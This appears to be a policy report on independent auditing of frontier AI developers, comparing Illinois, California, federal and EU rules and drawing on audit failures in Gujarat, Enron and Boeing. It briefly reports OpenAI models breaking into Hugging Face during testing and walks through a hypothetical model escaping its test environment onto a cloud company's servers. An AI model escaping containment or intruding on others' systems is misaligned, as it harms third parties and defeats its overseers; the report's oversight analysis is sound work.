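Only a government can compel a developer to cooperate. A law can require a developer to hire a verifier, keep records and answer questions, and can set penalties for lying. It can also prevent the developer from dismissing the verifier after an unwelcome finding.

Some tests also require secret knowledge. A private tester can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon, but may not know whether an unusual detail in the answer is harmless or a real design secret. A government scientist with access to classified information can tell. Hadfield and Clark recall that President Biden's 2023 executive order told the energy secretary to develop tests for threats including nuclear, biological and chemical ones. The Trump administration rescinded that order in January 2025, but such tests are still needed. The intelligence services may also know which groups are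 trying to misuse AI, and how, long before a private verifier could find out.

In an emergency, a government can seek a court order, open a criminal investigation, warn hospitals or power companies, and ask other countries for help. It also needs to test some models itself, both to have independent results to compare with those of its verifiers and to train the staff who supervise those verifiers.

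The United States and Britain already have small public bodies that do some of this. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assessing foreign models. Several proposals would give CAISI a new role, licensing private verifiers or setting their standards. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, under an earlier name, to provide what the government called "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". It tests models with their developers' cooperation and is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to delay a release.

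President Trump added a voluntary review on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order aims, among other things, to protect government and private computer systems from outside threats, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. In early August the White House went over the resulting framework with those three companies and Meta. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), developers may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, and the threshold for inclusion is classified.

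Government testers could use this time to look for dangers that private evaluators lack the clearance to recognise. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has failed to submit a model that met it. The review is also tied to public release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a check in the last month before release could easily have come too late.

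In September 2026 the administration also turned to private auditors. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord under which each company would set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and create a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord left open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

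The accord delegates verification but leaves government almost none of the powers that the proposals above would reserve for it. As Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. (Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications.) Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

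## Which laws now require or license private checking?

Illinois is so far the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California has passed two laws about the auditors themselves, Connecticut plans a small trial, and Virginia has ordered a study. A bill in Congress would demand more than any state does and override much of what the states have done. The European Union relies mainly on its own officials to check general-purpose models, who can appoint private experts to help.

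### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audit requirement covers large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same group covered by the framework duty in California's SB 53. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first reports until well into 2028 or later.

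The Illinois audit covers only the duties in one section of the Act. Under that section, a developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not directly cover it. An auditor might still notice an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

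The ban on misleading statements means auditors have a company's statements to check, as well as whether its conduct matches its framework. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report only because the company had chosen to share both. In Illinois, an auditor will have a legal right to the unredacted version of anything a developer publishes under the Act.

The right of access covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing a model, and a developer could argue that neither counts as "materials". This could be a serious gap if Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people. The developer may also restrict auditors' note-taking, make them work on its premises, and forbid them to remove or copy documents.

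The Act bars a developer and its auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether, for example, a consulting firm could audit a developer whose models it helps clients use. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, though no public body approves auditors in advance. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

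The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where needed. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out its commitments. The report must describe the methods and evidence used, name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

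Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. Officials who doubt a redaction would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see the removed text.

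Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer that skips its audit, breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The fine for skipping a first audit could therefore be less than the price of an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fine. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

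A developer may eventually be able to comply with Illinois law by following federal rules. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, but only if it requires independent audits and incident reporting at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September would probably not qualify, since it is voluntary and does not address incident reporting as Illinois requires.

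### California: designated verifiers and a register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the procedures and criteria for designating independent verification organisations. An applicant must describe its qualifications and its proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after misleading statements or a cybersecurity lapse.

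According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, releasing or operating an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary". Designated IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature, but only on their methods, funding, governance and any changes to their application, not on what they found at any company.

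The law is much weaker than the original bill. It omits the immunity that the March 2025 version offered certified developers and the rebuttable presumption of due care that was meant to replace that immunity. It also omits the commission that a later version included, along with that version's "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded minimum requirements. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed that later version.

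It provides instead that, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a fraud victim sues a developer, which produces a clean audit from the previous year. The judge or jury can count the audit in the developer's favour, but the victim can argue that the auditor never looked at fraud. An audit could also hurt the developer if the auditor had warned about the weakness and the company had ignored the warning. The law therefore avoids the main objection to a safe harbour, but it gives developers much less reason to seek an audit than the 2025 bill did.

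The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check of whether a developer follows its framework, as SB 53 requires, would qualify. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might not, unless it formed part of a check on legal compliance. METR could probably continue much of its present work without registering.

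Registration mostly requires auditors to disclose information. An auditor provides its business details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, from which it can redact trade secrets. It must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The Act does not require auditors to pass an examination before registering or the agency to test their methods.

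The rules on how registered auditors work are more demanding:

- They may not conduct an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- They may not audit a system or control that they materially helped to design, build or run.
- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
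- People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are taking part.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text lets them start negotiating a job as soon as their part in the audit ends, so an auditor could go easy on a future employer.

The audit report must set out the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also disclose any material gaps in the auditor's access. This matters because AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access. A developer can refuse to provide its test logs, but the auditor must report the refusal. The report goes to the company, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for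 at least 10 years.

Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Audit firms may not retaliate against employees who report violations. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them. That should help large accounting firms enter the market quickly, though an accounting licence is no evidence that its holder can examine a frontier model.

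The two laws may matter most as preparation for later ones. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards "a more complex ecosystem where there are more required or expected audits". OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally.

### Smaller steps in Connecticut and Virginia

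Connecticut plans to test IVOs before deciding whether to rely on them. In a pilot run by its Department of Consumer Protection, outside bodies will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), which described the plan before the bill passed, the department could approve up to five organisations, and an outside institute would evaluate the results and make recommendations. BABL AI (2026), an audit firm, reports that the pilot is part of Public Act 26-15, which began as Senate Bill 5, and starts on 1 July 2027. Fathom instead attributes the pilot to House Bill 5222 and describes it as voluntary.

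A trial with five verifiers could show how long an assessment takes, what it costs and whether two verifiers reach the same verdict on the same product. It would reveal little about catastrophic risk unless a frontier developer volunteered.

Virginia has not created any verifiers yet. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), which began as HB 797, directed a legislative commission to study the feasibility and effects of a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), including other states' methods and the cost to Virginia. The Act does not commit the state to licensing anyone. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026 (Williams Mullen, 2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as it hopes (*These three states laid the foundation for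 third-party audits*).

### The FRONTIER Act: two tiers of federal checking

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit, and very large ones to also undergo an adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO. The bill remains a proposal, and in late October the Transparency Coalition still said federal law on AI audits would come "eventually".

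The bill classifies developers by both revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, spent most of it on training and had $60 million in revenue over three years would therefore be too small for the Illinois audit but large enough for the federal one.

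The federal bill's yearly compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's, with almost the same rules on payment and the contents of the report. It would start a year after the bill became law and would check only whether the developer followed its framework. But the federal auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write vague ones.

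A very large developer would hire a licensed IVO to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The IVO would assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and response to detected risks, for internal use as well as public release. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months.

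The bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and, even with safeguards, has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 in 100, the expected harm is $300 billion and the model fails. No evaluator can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

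The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A second model with the same 1 in 100 risk but only $50 billion in benefits would fail. The people who receive the benefits may not be the people who bear the risk, and the bill does not specify whether benefits should count if a rival's safer model already provides them. IVOs would need economists as well as safety researchers, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. Regulations on how IVOs conduct assessments could settle some of these questions, but weighing benefits against risks would still depend heavily on judgement.

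The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften or delay it before the government saw it. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, went through comments and redactions at OpenAI before publication. The developer would have 14 days after receiving the IVO's report to describe how it would carry out the recommended fixes, and the IVO would then have seven days to give it a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a response that included this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

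Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it against the full text. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

A bad report would not automatically stop a release. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, blocking its access or missing a reporting duty, but none for failing the benefit-risk test or describing a plan that the IVO considers inadequate. The Under Secretary could issue regulations that make corrective action mandatory in some circumstances. Otherwise the government would rely on publicity or, in the worst cases, an emergency order.

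### Emergency orders, licences and immunity

If an IVO decided that a model's failure on the test posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

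A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving it, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding based on current facts. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order, but the government would not need the court's approval to extend a suspension. Anyone bound by an order who violated it could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

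This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any such order issued without following the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure the models it assessed met the benefit-risk standard. It could subcontract work to specialists, such as a biosecurity laboratory, but would remain responsible for the result. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

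An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed the benefit-risk test. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the fix. This gives IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses that their clients would prefer to keep quiet. It could also lead them to recommend fixes for every conceivable problem so that they could later point to the right one, which would make the serious warnings hard to find.

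Victims would have little chance of recovering money from a careless IVO. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would protect a licensed IVO from claims for losses connected with a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that met its obligations under the Act could not be guilty of it. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception does not cover property damage.

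The argument for this protection is that no small verifier could survive a claim over a catastrophe, and that few would apply for a licence without it. The drawback is that the threat of a lawsuit would no longer deter mere negligence by an IVO, leaving only the risk to its licence and reputation. Unlike California's 2025 proposal, the bill gives developers no comparable immunity.

### What would happen to the state laws?

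The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about frontier risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Illinois audit requirement clearly falls within the auditing category. Illinois might argue that a duty already in force is not "new", but a court could well reject this because the bill covers enforcement as well as adoption. Much of California's SB 53 would be vulnerable for the same reason.

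California's two newer laws would have a better chance of surviving the bill, because SB 813 imposes no duties on developers and AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors. Illinois's whistleblower protections might also survive, since the bill does not list them among the three areas. Their survival would matter because the bill has none of its own.

States would keep some influence over developers through their attorneys general, who could opt in to receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue developers that violated the reporting and assessment requirements. But states would lose a useful Illinois rule that forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal version would cover a statement only if it appears in the report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model and the developer knows that it is inaccurate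 or gives a false impression.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Auditors who check compliance with state law; IVOs that apply | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
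| What the outsider checks | One section of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's own framework | Whether safeguards make benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| How often | Every year | No required audits | Every year | At least every six months |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | No right of access | Materials, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, staff and systems |
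| Independence | No financial interest; pay cannot depend on the result | No impairing interest; no auditing one's own work | Same as Illinois | Independence from the AI industry, as a condition of the licence |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Not required for audit reports | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Same, with official review of redactions |
| Main sanction | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Removal from the register | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; loss of the IVO's licence |
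| Start | January 2028 | IVO criteria by January 2028; register in January 2029 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licensed IVO can take clients |

### One escape under two laws

In a hypothetical case set in 2029, a very large developer is testing an unreleased model. On 1 March, its staff discover that the model has escaped its test environment and run for nine hours on a cloud company's servers. Nobody is hurt, the damage comes to $2 million, and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer.

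In Illinois the developer would not have to report the escape as a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the escape does not meet the other parts of the definition. It might appear in the developer's next quarterly summary to the state, which would be confidential, if the developer had assessed what it meant for catastrophic risk. An employee who saw a specific and substantial danger to public safety could report it to the attorney general with legal protection.

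The auditor might not learn about the escape until the yearly audit. If the framework set out a procedure for such events, the auditor would check whether staff had followed it. If the auditor finished on 1 November, the public would see a summary and a redacted report by 1 December, nine months after the escape, and might not be able to tell from them that the escape had happened.

Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident. In this example, the developer would have to notify the Under Secretary by 4 March, and state attorneys general who had opted in could also get the report. The bill does not require the developer to tell its IVO separately, so the Under Secretary orders an extra assessment. If the IVO concluded on 12 March that the model could escape again and cripple hospital computer systems across the country, it would have to refer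 the danger to the Secretary by 15 March and file a supplemental report by 19 March.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 16 March banning all use of the model. Congressional committees must receive a copy by 19 March. The order lapses by 30 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. The public could still not have seen the provisional order by then, because the bill requires publication of final orders and regular assessment reports, but not of provisional orders or supplemental reports.

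Neither law would require the developer to warn the cloud company. The federal system would give officials the facts within days and a way to act on them, but a victim like Hugging Face could still have to wait for the developer to come forward.

### The European Union: experts who work for the regulator

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct power to examine general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

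The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than Illinois could fine it for a single violation.

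The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, but does not always require outside testing. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it can leave a new model with no outside test.

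A developer that signs the Code selects its own evaluators. When the Commission orders an evaluation under Article 92, it selects experts who report to it, so they do not need the developer to select them again.

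## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

When the European Commission orders an evaluation under Article 92, it picks the experts. Nearly everywhere else in AI, the developer picks the auditor and usually pays it. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that dislikes its auditor can look for a more lenient one. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition between verifiers, which is supposed to improve their work, makes this problem worse.

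A lenient auditor can usually produce a favourable report without lying. Desai describes an evaluator that runs only the narrow tests it was asked to run and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Narrow work is also cheaper, and an auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless firms can undercut careful ones.

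An auditor also risks losing its whole business if it is caught hiding a problem. Suppose a firm has ten clients, each worth $1 million in future profit, and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and keeps $9 million. If it stays quiet, it keeps all ten clients unless someone finds out, in which case it loses its licence and the whole $10 million. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, staying quiet is worth $9.5 million on average, which is more than the firm would keep by reporting. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, staying quiet is worth only $8 million, so the firm does better to report the problem.

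If the firm had only three clients, as an auditor of frontier developers might, an honest report would leave it with $2 million, while staying silent with a 20 per cent chance of exposure would leave it with an expected $2.4 million. The chance of exposure would have to be above one in three for the risk of losing its licence to outweigh the lost contract. If a regulator assigned the clients, the firm would not lose work by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of exposure would be enough to make honesty the better choice.

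### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, take air and water samples and have a laboratory analyse them.

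The old rules already included some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples.

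The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the work and a small profit.
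- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

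The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. The improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

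About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

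The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work, or take a bribe. Auditors known to be lenient would still win business if companies chose their own auditors.

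They estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat later adopted much of it. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. (J-PAL is a research network that Duflo co-founded.) 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors get a predetermined fee.

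### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

The same firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed, which is the most useful result for AI oversight. A law that only required checks of auditors' qualifications would not have fixed Gujarat's audits, because the firms were already certified.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers before the experiment, and nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators. METR has published findings that its hosts are unlikely to have welcomed. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

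Repeat checks are also harder in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the readings. A second AI auditor can likewise rerun a dangerous-capability test or review the same release records, but honest experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. A bonus for accuracy therefore suits compliance audits better than adequacy assessments.

Random assignment also depends on the number of firms. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, random assignment is much less useful, and the developer will soon meet each of them again. An AI auditor may also need months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, as they do in financial auditing. They add that reputation disciplines auditors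 better in concentrated markets, although recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

An honest audit might have less effect in Illinois than in Gujarat, because Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity, while the fines in Illinois are small for a frontier developer.

### Rating agencies, Enron and Boeing

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages and other loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favorable view. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of agencies' ratings. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business. The other compared an agency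 paid by the issuers of debt with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Issuers still choose and pay credit rating agencies, despite attempts at reform. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, so they would earn something even if the issuer chose another agency. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to new structured securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced it with a study.

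The problem at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, was that its auditor also sold it other services. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. A partner who challenged the accounts would have risked losing both the audit fees and the fees for other work. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned.

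Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a board that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies still pay the firms that audit them.

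Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models while earning money from helping businesses deploy AI, which raises a milder version of the Enron question.

Boeing shows what can happen when the checker works for the company. The US aviation regulator had authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf, while Boeing still controlled their pay and careers. Late in development, Boeing increased the power of a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Some government officials who needed to know about the change did not know about it. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A 2020 law kept delegation but required the regulator to approve each employee who acts for it, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with their work.

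Auditors can depend on the companies they audit in different ways, so a rule written for one kind of dependence can easily miss another. For example, neither a consulting ban at Boeing nor upfront fees at Enron would have helped. METR takes no fees, but OpenAI and Anthropic give it free use of their models and decide whether it gets access.

### What AI laws use and leave out

| Remedy | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
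|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cannot depend on the result | Yes | Only through the general independence rule | Yes |
| Ban on financial interests | Yes, but undefined | Yes, if they would impair independence | Yes; IVOs must also be independent of the AI industry |
| Rotation of audit firms | No | No | No |
| Regulator assigns the auditor | No | No | No |
| Pooled funding | No | No | No |
| Routine re-checks | No | No, but the agency can investigate complaints | No, but officials can order extra assessments |
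| Main sanction for careless auditors | None in the Act | Removal from the register | For IVOs, loss of licence, with near-immunity from lawsuits |

The American laws and the bill mostly regulate the auditor's interests during an audit, and do much less about its interest in being rehired. An Illinois auditor will get the same fee whether its report is favourable or unfavourable, but a developer that dislikes the report can hire someone else the following year. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* rates a separate organisation paid by the audited company as less independent than one that is appointed and paid by another party and has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms today have only the weaker kind of independence.

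Restrictions on auditors' financial interests would be more useful if they also covered other services that auditors sell to developers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. California already bars auditors from checking systems they helped to build, but a firm could still audit a developer's safety controls while earning far more from that developer for unrelated consulting, unless someone could show that the consulting impaired the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest.

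Under mandatory rotation, a new auditor examines the company afresh, and the old one knows that its successor may find what it missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because plants could replace one lenient firm with another. Rotation also loses what the old auditor has learned, and a developer could run out of qualified firms within a few years.

If the regulator assigns auditors, an auditor no longer depends on the developer for its next contract. Developers should still be able to refuse some assignments, since a developer may have good reason to reject an auditor that recently worked for a rival. But if each developer could reject one auditor without giving a reason, they could all reject the strictest, which would then get no work. Developers should therefore have to give a reason, and the regulator should decide whether it is good enough.

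Under pooled funding, developers would pay a levy and a public body would pay the auditors. A levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue would raise $2 million from a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more. The public body would need protection from political pressure, because whoever controls the pool could also favour lenient auditors or punish a developer they disliked.

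Re-checks may be the easiest addition to existing laws. A state agency could pick one audit in five after the reports came in and have a second team repeat part of the work. As in Gujarat, the second team should not compete for the original audits, or it would gain from making its rivals look bad. The re-check should also cover the scope of the original audit, because a second team that repeated only the first auditor's tests would miss anything the first auditor had left out.

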